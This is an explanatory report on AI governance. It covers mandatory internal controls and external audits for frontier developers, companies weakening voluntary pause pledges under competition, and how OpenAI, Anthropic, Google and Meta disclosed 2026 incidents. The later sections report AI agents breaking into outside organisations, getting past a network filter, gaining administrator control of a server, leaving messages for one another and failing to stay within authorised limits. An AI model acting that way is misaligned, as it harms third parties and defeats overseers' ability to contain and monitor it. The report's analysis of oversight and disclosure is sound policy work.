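# Mandatory Internal Controls and External Audit for AI Developers

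## What internal controls and external audits are

Internal controls and external audits are two ways to check whether a company does what it claims or what the law requires. An internal control is a procedure inside a company meant to prevent or detect a specified failure, such as a bank's rule that large payments need a second signature. An external audit is an examination by an outside body, with access to non-public information, of a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. Listed companies have long been subject to both for their financial accounts. Lawmakers are now extending them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they fear catastrophic failures, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into other people's computer systems.

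In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to enact a law requiring such audits (DLA Piper, 2026). The requirement applies to large frontier developers, which the law firm Cooley describes as those with models trained on more than 10²⁶ computing operations and annual revenue above $500 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law follows the same template as earlier ones in California and New York. A central part of all three is the frontier AI framework, a developer's written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models.

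The vocabulary is easier to follow with one rule from such a framework in hand. Suppose a developer has written that it will release no model until its staff have finished testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a reviewer has gone through the results. (The company is imaginary, and so are the details of how it works.)

### One rule, from the test team to the board

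The written rule becomes an internal control only when the company assigns people to carry it out, keeps a record and has a way to block violations. A test team runs the biological tests on the exact version of the model due for release and files the results. A reviewer from outside the product team reads them and either signs or refuses to. The release system then accepts only a version with the reviewer's signature, which makes this a preventive control. The company can add a detective control by having someone compare the list of live models with the list of signatures every week, to find any release that bypassed the block.

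Managers are responsible for supervision. An executive owns the rule, makes sure the test team has enough time and staff, and handles last-minute requests for exceptions before a launch. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists release gates, escalation and override controls among the arrangements that need checking. Override controls probably deserve the closest look, since a company can use an override to put a launch date ahead of the rule without technically breaking it.

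Internal audit is a team inside the company, independent of the managers it checks, that tests whether controls work. It reports to the board because a head of audit who answered to the executive in charge of a launch would have to criticise the person who sets their pay. Internal auditors can test a control without repeating it for every model. For the release rule, they might look up when the tests ended, when the reviewer signed and when the model went out for each of the past year's releases, and check whether any of these steps happened in the wrong order.

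They would have to look beyond the dates, though. Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three layers, and each exposes a different way for the rule to fail:

- Model level: do the biological tests reflect what the model can really do, including when a determined user tries to get round its refusals?
- System level: could an engineer push a model out without the signature, and would the logs show it?
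- Governance level: who can override the reviewer, and does the board hear about it?

In Gomez and colleagues' comparison, model-level work gives the most direct signal of danger, but it costs the most and goes out of date fastest, while governance arrangements change slowly. Auditors would therefore need to recheck the tests far more often than the override procedure. Gomez and colleagues also cite a 2024 figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days. At that pace, an annual audit would cover about three releases. In December 2025, they found little evidence that anyone was providing this wider kind of assurance at frontier developers, over either governance or compliance with the companies' own frameworks.

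An external auditor is more independent of the company than its internal audit team and provides a conclusion that outsiders can use. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), this kind of auditing means that a third party with deep but secure access to non-public information checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and measures its systems and practices against the standards that apply to them. For the release rule, the auditor would obtain the test records and release logs, interview the reviewer without a manager present, and perhaps repeat some of the tests. The auditor can also examine the internal audit team's work and rely on it where it is sound. A material deviation is a departure from a requirement serious enough that the auditor must report it, whether or not management agrees.

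How much weight an audit's conclusion can bear depends on its assurance level, which is the confidence justified by the auditor's access and tests. An auditor who reads the sign-off sheets that the company hands over can confirm that those sheets are in order, but extracting the release log directly from the company's servers would support a much stronger conclusion. To conclude that no release escaped the rule, the auditor must also know that the log is complete, and perhaps that no one is running an untested model internally under another name. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and treat it as the core difficulty at high assurance levels. They propose four levels and consider the upper two not yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, a clean audit of the release rule would mean that a competent outsider examined a defined body of evidence and found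 no serious breach, but it would not rule out deliberate deception by the developer.

The board approves the internal auditors' plan for the year and reads their reports. It should also get the external auditor's full report, though the public may see only a summary or a redacted version. A useful page for directors on the release rule would state how many models the company released, how many times someone used the override and who approved it, what the tests on those models later showed, and what management will change and by when. According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice similarly requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for assessing their own risk management and to report the results to the board or its equivalent.

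### Evaluations, certificates and inspections

The biological tests in the example are model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation can be part of an audit, but it is not an audit of the company. The test team could test one version of the model flawlessly while the product team ships a later version that nobody has tested. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole organisation by one component. Developers already commission outside evaluations. For example, METR tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research tests them for scheming and deception, and Irregular tests their capacity for cyberattack. These evaluations alone do not establish whether the release gate works.

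Audits are also limited by the quality of the evaluations they rely on. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. An auditor can confirm that the biological tests ran on time without knowing whether they would detect the danger.

A certification is an outside body's statement that a company or product meets a published standard, usually for a fixed period. Frontier developers hold security certifications such as ISO and SOC 2. These concern information security, so a developer could hold all of them without having a release rule. A certificate shows only that the standard was met, whereas an audit report should set out the scope, the reasoning and any faults, and a good audit can reach an unfavourable conclusion.

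In a government inspection, officials use legal powers to examine a company or its model. An external auditor is normally a private body that the company itself hires. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act, a bill from November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, and that deployment would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. No private auditor has that power. Josh Gottheimer, the bill's sponsor, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His argument carries weight for biological weapons, where some of the information needed to judge a test is classified. But relying on government alone also has problems. Brundage and colleagues doubt that the state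 has enough technical expertise or can move fast enough, and even an expert review before release does not establish whether the company is still following its own release rule a year later.

### Following the rule, and having a good rule

A developer can comply perfectly with a control that provides almost no protection. Suppose its staff complete and review a biological test before every release, and both internal audit and the external auditor find no exceptions, but the test is a short quiz of textbook questions and the company chose the pass mark after seeing the scores.

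Auditors need records to check that a company followed its own rules, and an outside standard to judge whether those rules are good enough. Few such standards exist for frontier AI. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from a campaign group that supports audit laws, names only one generally recognised framework for AI risk, a voluntary one published by the US standards institute NIST in 2023. Brundage and colleagues include both tasks in their definition of an audit, but concede that auditing depends on having meaningful standards to audit against.

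State law has so far left most of the content of internal controls to developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach for California because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the field changes quickly, and an official rulebook written too early could lock in policies that do not work. Developers therefore design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The drawback is that a company can choose standards it will easily meet.

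Illinois law partly allows auditors to judge a developer's rules as well as its compliance with them. According to Cooley's summary, the auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied, assesses its internal controls and recommends improvements. The developer's framework must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. An auditor could use these requirements to criticise a weak biological test. However, the summary mentions no fixed pass mark, and "best practice" among a handful of companies may be whatever those companies already do.

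### Why published documents are not enough

Having developers publish their frameworks and test results leaves the underlying evidence in the developers' hands, although it would be cheaper than requiring controls and audits. A published summary might state that the biological tests were complete, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the team tested the version that went on sale, how hard they tried to draw out dangerous answers, or whether the reviewer's first verdict was negative. Brundage and colleagues likewise say that public information in general rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

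Publishing everything would not solve this, because some of the secrecy is legitimate. A full account of the tests, including the questions the model answered best, would help the people the rule is meant to stop. Developers already withhold details of how they think an attacker might use a model to make such weapons. An auditor is appealing because it can read the sensitive material under a duty of confidentiality and publish a conclusion without revealing that material. Companies routinely have similar arrangements with financial auditors and with the security testers they hire to break into their networks.

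The developer also has an interest in the answer. It gains from releasing early, and a rival may launch during a week spent repeating a biological test. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off too soon to meet a deadline. Even without lying, people who have worked towards a launch for months can convince themselves that a doubtful result doesn't matter.

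This is a good argument for outside scrutiny, but the direct evidence for audits of frontier developers is weaker. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work at organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations could gain work if audits became compulsory. The paper's best AI example is testing by British and US government institutes, which found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This supports the claim that outsiders notice things insiders miss, but it is weaker evidence that a private auditor could find a broken sign-off procedure, because the testers were governments and they were evaluating models.

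Finding a fault also doesn't fix it. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". If an auditor reports that an executive overrode the biological reviewer, a board, a regulator or a court still has to impose consequences.

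### The model from financial reporting

US financial reporting faced a similar problem a generation ago. Arthur Andersen, then one of the largest accounting firms, signed off on the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires the management of a listed company to assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls, separate from its opinion on the accounts. The reasoning is that correct accounts in one year may be luck, while working controls give some reason to trust next year's. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards and inspects and disciplines auditors. This division of labour carries over to AI fairly well, since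 an executive can vouch for the release rule and an outsider can check. The standards for judging compliance are much harder to carry over, because a financial auditor has detailed accounting rules and can compare a cash balance with the bank's own records, while a biological test offers nothing as firm.

### The main instruments in December 2026

In the United States, binding duties on frontier developers come from the states. Tam notes in *United States*, a late November 2026 survey of American frontier AI rules, that the federal administration has favoured voluntary safeguards and that the proposals in Congress have yet to become law. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, would set national rules that include independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Another, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to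 keep the ability to shut their systems down (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, but Lau, Frame and colleagues thought it still unclear what shape AI legislation would take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

California's SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations, outside bodies that the state designates as competent to assess AI risks, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not expressly require developers to hire one. The table's Illinois dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, while Cooley gives January 2028 for the whole law. Australia announced plans in November for mandatory protections, but no draft legislation accompanied them, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety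 And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

| Instrument | What it provides | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published frameworks and incident reports | Binding since January 2026 | Tam |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties, without an audit | Binding from January 2027 | Tam; Cooley |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual external audits from January 2028 | Binding from January 2027 | Latham & Watkins |
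| California AB 1405 | A state register that AI auditors must join | Binding on auditors | Transparency Coalition |
| California SB 813 | State designation of independent verification organizations | Voluntary for developers | GovBuddy |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Board-level assurance over risk management | Voluntary to sign | Gomez and colleagues |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Industry-led safeguards | Voluntary | Tam |
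| FRONTIER Act (US) | National rules, including independent audits | Proposed | Ripon Advance |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Shutdown capability and federal power to order its use | Proposed | Broadband Breakfast |
| American AI Security Act (US) | National Security Agency review before release | Proposed | MeriTalk |
| Australian frontier AI protections | Security controls, independent evaluation and a new regulator | Proposed | Piper Alderman |

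## Whether AI companies have kept voluntary safety commitments under competition

A voluntary commitment is a promise that no law requires a company to make. Frontier developers have made several rounds of them since 2023, some to governments and some in their own frameworks. Such a promise is much harder for a company to keep when a rival is close, for example when the rival is about to launch and the company needs two more weeks to finish its tests for biological risks.

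### Why it is hard for one company to wait

In a hypothetical case, two developers, A and B, are about equally strong, and each has a model that is ready except for two more weeks of safety tests. Each can wait or release now. The invented numbers below represent how well each company does, with A's result first.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases now** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

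If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting too but 4 by releasing, because it has the market to itself for a fortnight. If B releases, A gets nothing by waiting and 1 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is reckless or doubts the danger.

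The result depends on the table's assumed ranking of outcomes, in which a head start is worth more to a company than a fully tested model, and the company left waiting does worst. The companies in the table also choose only once, with no legally enforceable agreement and no liability for harm that a bad release does to other people.

Liability changes the result if it is large enough. With these numbers, waiting becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, once the expected penalty for an early release exceeds 1. A fine of 6 is enough if the chance of getting caught is one in four (an expected penalty of 1.5), but not if it is one in ten (0.6). This is much of the case for audits, since they raise the chance of detection without requiring a larger fine. Damage to a company's reputation works the same way, but only if customers find out.

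Repeated dealings also help. Suppose the two companies face the same choice at every launch, and each waits until the other cheats, then releases early from then on. A company that cheats gets a payoff of 4 once and 1 at each later launch, while a company that keeps waiting gets 3 every time. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a company values the next launch at least a third as much as the present one. If cheating goes undetected for one extra launch, that threshold rises from 33% to about 58%. A company that expects a single lead to settle the whole contest will hardly value later launches at all, so repetition won't discourage it from cheating.

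The payoffs may also be ranked in the wrong order. If customers dislike a rushed model so much that releasing alone is worth only 2, each company prefers to wait, as long as it is sure the other will too. Such companies need proof of what their rival is doing more than they need penalties.

### How companies score against their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two people independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. On average, companies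 met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83% and Anthropic second with 80%, while Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%.

Companies did best on commitments that suited their business or required little effort. All sixteen reported what their models can do, which also helps to advertise them. The average for watermarking was 92%, but several companies got their points because they had no audio or image models to watermark. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The paper gives the average on this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is possible with eleven zeros and a top score of two-thirds. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

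A score of zero is weak evidence of a broken promise, though, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child exploitation. They also could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership may help, but it is at least as likely that the biggest developers have larger safety teams and publish more.

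The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and broader. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is listed as a C in the table of grades but a C+ in the text. The reviewers also found that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

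These grades compare companies with the reviewers' own standards, so a company can fail without breaking any promise. The institute relied mainly on public documents, had to assume that official company reports were truthful, and got survey answers from only five of the nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its fears. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. A more relaxed panel would have given higher marks. But the index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold, and this finding depends much less on the panel's judgment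 because anyone can check it by comparing the old frameworks with the new ones.

All four companies had also signed commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the law firm Freshfields, each signatory agreed to publish a framework defining the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Shortly after that deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short on at least one commitment.

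More companies published frameworks later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in December 2025, by which time four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories. An earlier list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named Mistral, Minimax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) as signatories without one, and the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had none in mid-2026. Of the twelve frameworks, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. METR recorded whether a framework contained such a condition, not how firmly it bound the company. OpenAI's framework counts towards both totals, although it had included an escape clause since April 2025.

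### Pledges that depend on what rivals do

Under its updated framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are real limits, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers add that the company's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception allowing these adjustments when it appeared.

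A promise that depends on what rivals do can still be useful. In the repeated version of the game, both companies keep waiting if each follows the strategy "I will wait as long as you wait." The strategy fails when neither can see what the other is doing. A developer knows when a rival has launched a model, but it can rarely tell how good the rival's biological tests were. It might lower its own safeguards because of a wrong guess about those tests, and a third developer could then cite that as a reason to lower its own.

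Anthropic's February 2026 change to its safety framework drew wide attention, partly because the company had been the first to publish such a framework, in September 2023. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outran its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not include this pledge. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies, such as maintaining its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, from recommendations for the whole industry that it will not promise to follow alone.

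Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections match theirs.

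In the payoff table, a company loses least by waiting in those situations, because either no rival is close enough to profit or the rivals are being careful too. In a close race with one careless rival, a company would have lost a lot by keeping the old pledge, and the new policy contains no promise to delay in that case.

Anthropic's main reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument goes further than the payoff table by claiming that waiting alone harms everyone, not only the company that waits. It could be correct, but it is also convenient, since almost any leading developer could make the same argument. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen.

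Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change in a post published the same day. The company had found it hard to tell whether its models had crossed its danger thresholds. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended. A single company may also be unable to put some of the safeguards for more capable models in place. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Governments had also moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

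Observers disagree about whether this was a broken promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, note that a footnote in the older versions contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only to an "extreme emergency". The second version widened it to any case in which another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The pledge was therefore already conditional when Anthropic dropped it, although many readers had taken it as binding and the company had not corrected them.

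Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change but came to see it as the better option, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that a company won't keep. They still worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. A legal duty with the same trigger would create the same incentive, unless someone other than the developer decides when a model has crossed the threshold.

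To make up for the lost pledge, version 3.0 introduced risk reports on Anthropic's models every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, which the company does not treat as hard commitments. It also kept a yearly outside check on whether Anthropic follows the policy's main procedures. Williams and Freund object that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that outside review of the risk reports is required only under narrow conditions. In April 2026, version 3.2 loosened that restriction by allowing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the board, to request such reviews (Anthropic 2026).

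By Anthropic's own account, the older policy changed what the company did. It developed filters to block dangerous biological and chemical content because its rules required them, and switched on the stricter set of protections in May 2025. It says it applied the safeguards even when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also reported its own lapses in 2024, including evaluations that finished three days late and tests that lacked some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. These lapses are small, and a company chooses which ones to disclose. Still, the May 2025 protections are a fairly good example of a voluntary rule working, and Anthropic's account does not suggest that a public incident forced it to act. But Anthropic also says the costs were reasonable, so the episode is weak evidence of how it would have behaved if they had been ruinous.

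One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its safety framework and that Meta had also retreated. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive each expressed support for having the option to slow or pause development. But according to the Future of Life Institute, each made this conditional on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify. None of the companies has offered to pause first, and the proposals do not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

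### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some of their work after security incidents, without waiting for other companies to do the same. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then suspended the deployment-focused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after some of its models breached outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

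OpenAI took a larger step in late September, when it said it would pause all training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run before extending the pause to its other work on these models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead connects the pause with incidents during the summer, and reports that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. News came on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model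 after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions fit poorly with the simple payoff table. OpenAI held back its October launch even though Anthropic, a close rival, had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Holding back hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because it had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra earlier in September. Even so, a company that cared only about launching first would have fixed what it could and kept the October date.

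The timing suggests that incidents did much to prompt the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. All of the pauses followed events in which the companies' own agents had gone where they should not have, and most of those events had become public or were about to. The effect of the threat of legislation is harder to isolate. Illinois had enacted its audit requirement in July. The August pauses came before Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026), and the September pauses came after it. By then OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules.

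GPT-6.1 Astra is the best case for self-regulation, because OpenAI's own tests found the fault before any customer had the model. But when OpenAI decided not to go ahead, investigators were already asking questions and an earlier failure was fresh in the news. A second break-in would have harmed the company far more than the first. In the table's terms, the expected penalty for going ahead had probably risen above the value of a head start. Self-interest would lead a company in that position to stop, even if it had no commitment to safety.

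A clearer test would be a case in which a company privately found a serious danger, with no incident or inquiry, and cancelled a launch because of it. Such cases may exist, but outsiders would seldom hear of them, so their absence from the public record proves little. Outsiders would also seldom hear of cases in which a company found such a danger and launched anyway. An auditor with access to test results and release decisions could count both kinds of case.

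The incidents seem to have mattered more than the written pledges. Anthropic paused some of its training about six months after removing its pledge to pause. It had always kept the option, and in April it clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But that freedom also covers how much to stop and when to start again, and both companies decided this for themselves.

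### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes a one-page document with four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and the possibility that a model hacks into other systems.
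- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are really operating as intended.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the reports of both and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

The Accord follows the same chain as the release-rule example, from the control to the board, but it leaves most of the difficult decisions open. It sets no qualifications or independence rules for auditors, no methods for their tests, and no requirement to publish the results. It also does not specify what the board committee must do about a serious finding. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. According to the text, turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

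Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) compares the Accord with the promises that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. Drawing on lessons from those promises, Wang and colleagues wanted future commitments to be precise, to suit each company's role in the industry, and to let the public verify what companies had done. The Accord is more focused than the 2023 list, with six signatories and a single subject. It became precise only on 3 December, when administration officials and the companies set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

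| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord |

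The wording is softest for the board meeting, which the companies "will aim to" hold by its date. The sequence is also odd, because companies are to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine. An auditor hired on 31 December is unlikely to have tested much by the end of January, so the first board reviews will probably depend on what management tells the directors. The White House statement, as CNA reports it, gives no date for a first audit report. In February 2027, an outsider could confirm that a company had hired an auditor and held a board meeting, if the company announced both, but not whether the controls worked.

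Shared deadlines ease one part of the incentive problem, because no signatory has to go first. But a company could still choose an undemanding auditor or give it little to look at, and its rivals would have no way to tell. The signatories plan to meet regularly to establish standards, which could reduce this problem. Agreements between competitors also carry legal risk. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development. The companies might be better off if both waited, as in the top left of the payoff table, but a private agreement to wait could get them sued. A law that put the same duty on all of them would reduce the need for such an agreement.

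## How AI companies disclosed, delayed or withheld risks and incidents

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026, mostly during tests of the models' hacking ability. The known damage was small, but the break-ins happened close together, and for most of them there is a fairly good record of when the company found out and when it told anyone else.

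Concealment means withholding or misstating what a developer knows about a risk or incident, or disclosing it late. A company that has not noticed a break-in is not concealing it, even if the victim goes uninformed for a long time. The date the company learned of an incident therefore matters more than the date it happened.

### Five cases and their dates

The Hugging Face dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The dates for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, come from a timeline that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) compiled from government emails and texts. Anthropic gave its own dates in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta and Google published much less, so their rows rely on press reports.

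| Case | Event | Company knew | Company told those affected | First public account | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the Medicare statistics portal | 18 June, US time | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI told the government, which announced it |
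| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, reaching two of the three | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta and one company | Unclear | Unclear, probably by late July | Unclear | 5 August | The Information, then Meta |
| Google and three companies | May | End of July | Unclear | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal, then Google |

In the Medicare incident, 84 days passed between the access (US date) and the notice (Australian date), or 83 days if both are dated in Australian time. OpenAI had documented the incident by day 55 at the latest, so it knew about it for at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia.

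The public did not learn of the breach for another two weeks, a delay to which OpenAI and the Australian government both contributed. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

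### Why the disclosures came late

A company may disclose an event late because it had not detected it, was still investigating it, judged it too minor to report, or chose to keep quiet. More than one of these reasons can apply, and a long delay alone does not show which.

Anthropic's delay was mostly due to not detecting the incidents. The earliest happened in April, but the company found all three within a day of starting to search its records on 23 July. It notified the victims three days later, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments were involved, could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Google also seems not to have known about its May incidents until Irregular told it at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked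 three other companies* (2026).

The Hugging Face case is harder to classify. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face the same day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* measures the delay from the intrusion, but for almost all of that time OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents were responsible.

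Some of its staff had seen warning signs, though:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software server. They took it offline and applied fixes, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

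OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also reports that its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* treats the company as having known of the problem since late May. The accounts differ on whether a company "knows" something when one team sees it or when someone with authority understands it. Either way, the dates fit a failure to pass information upwards better than a decision to hide it.

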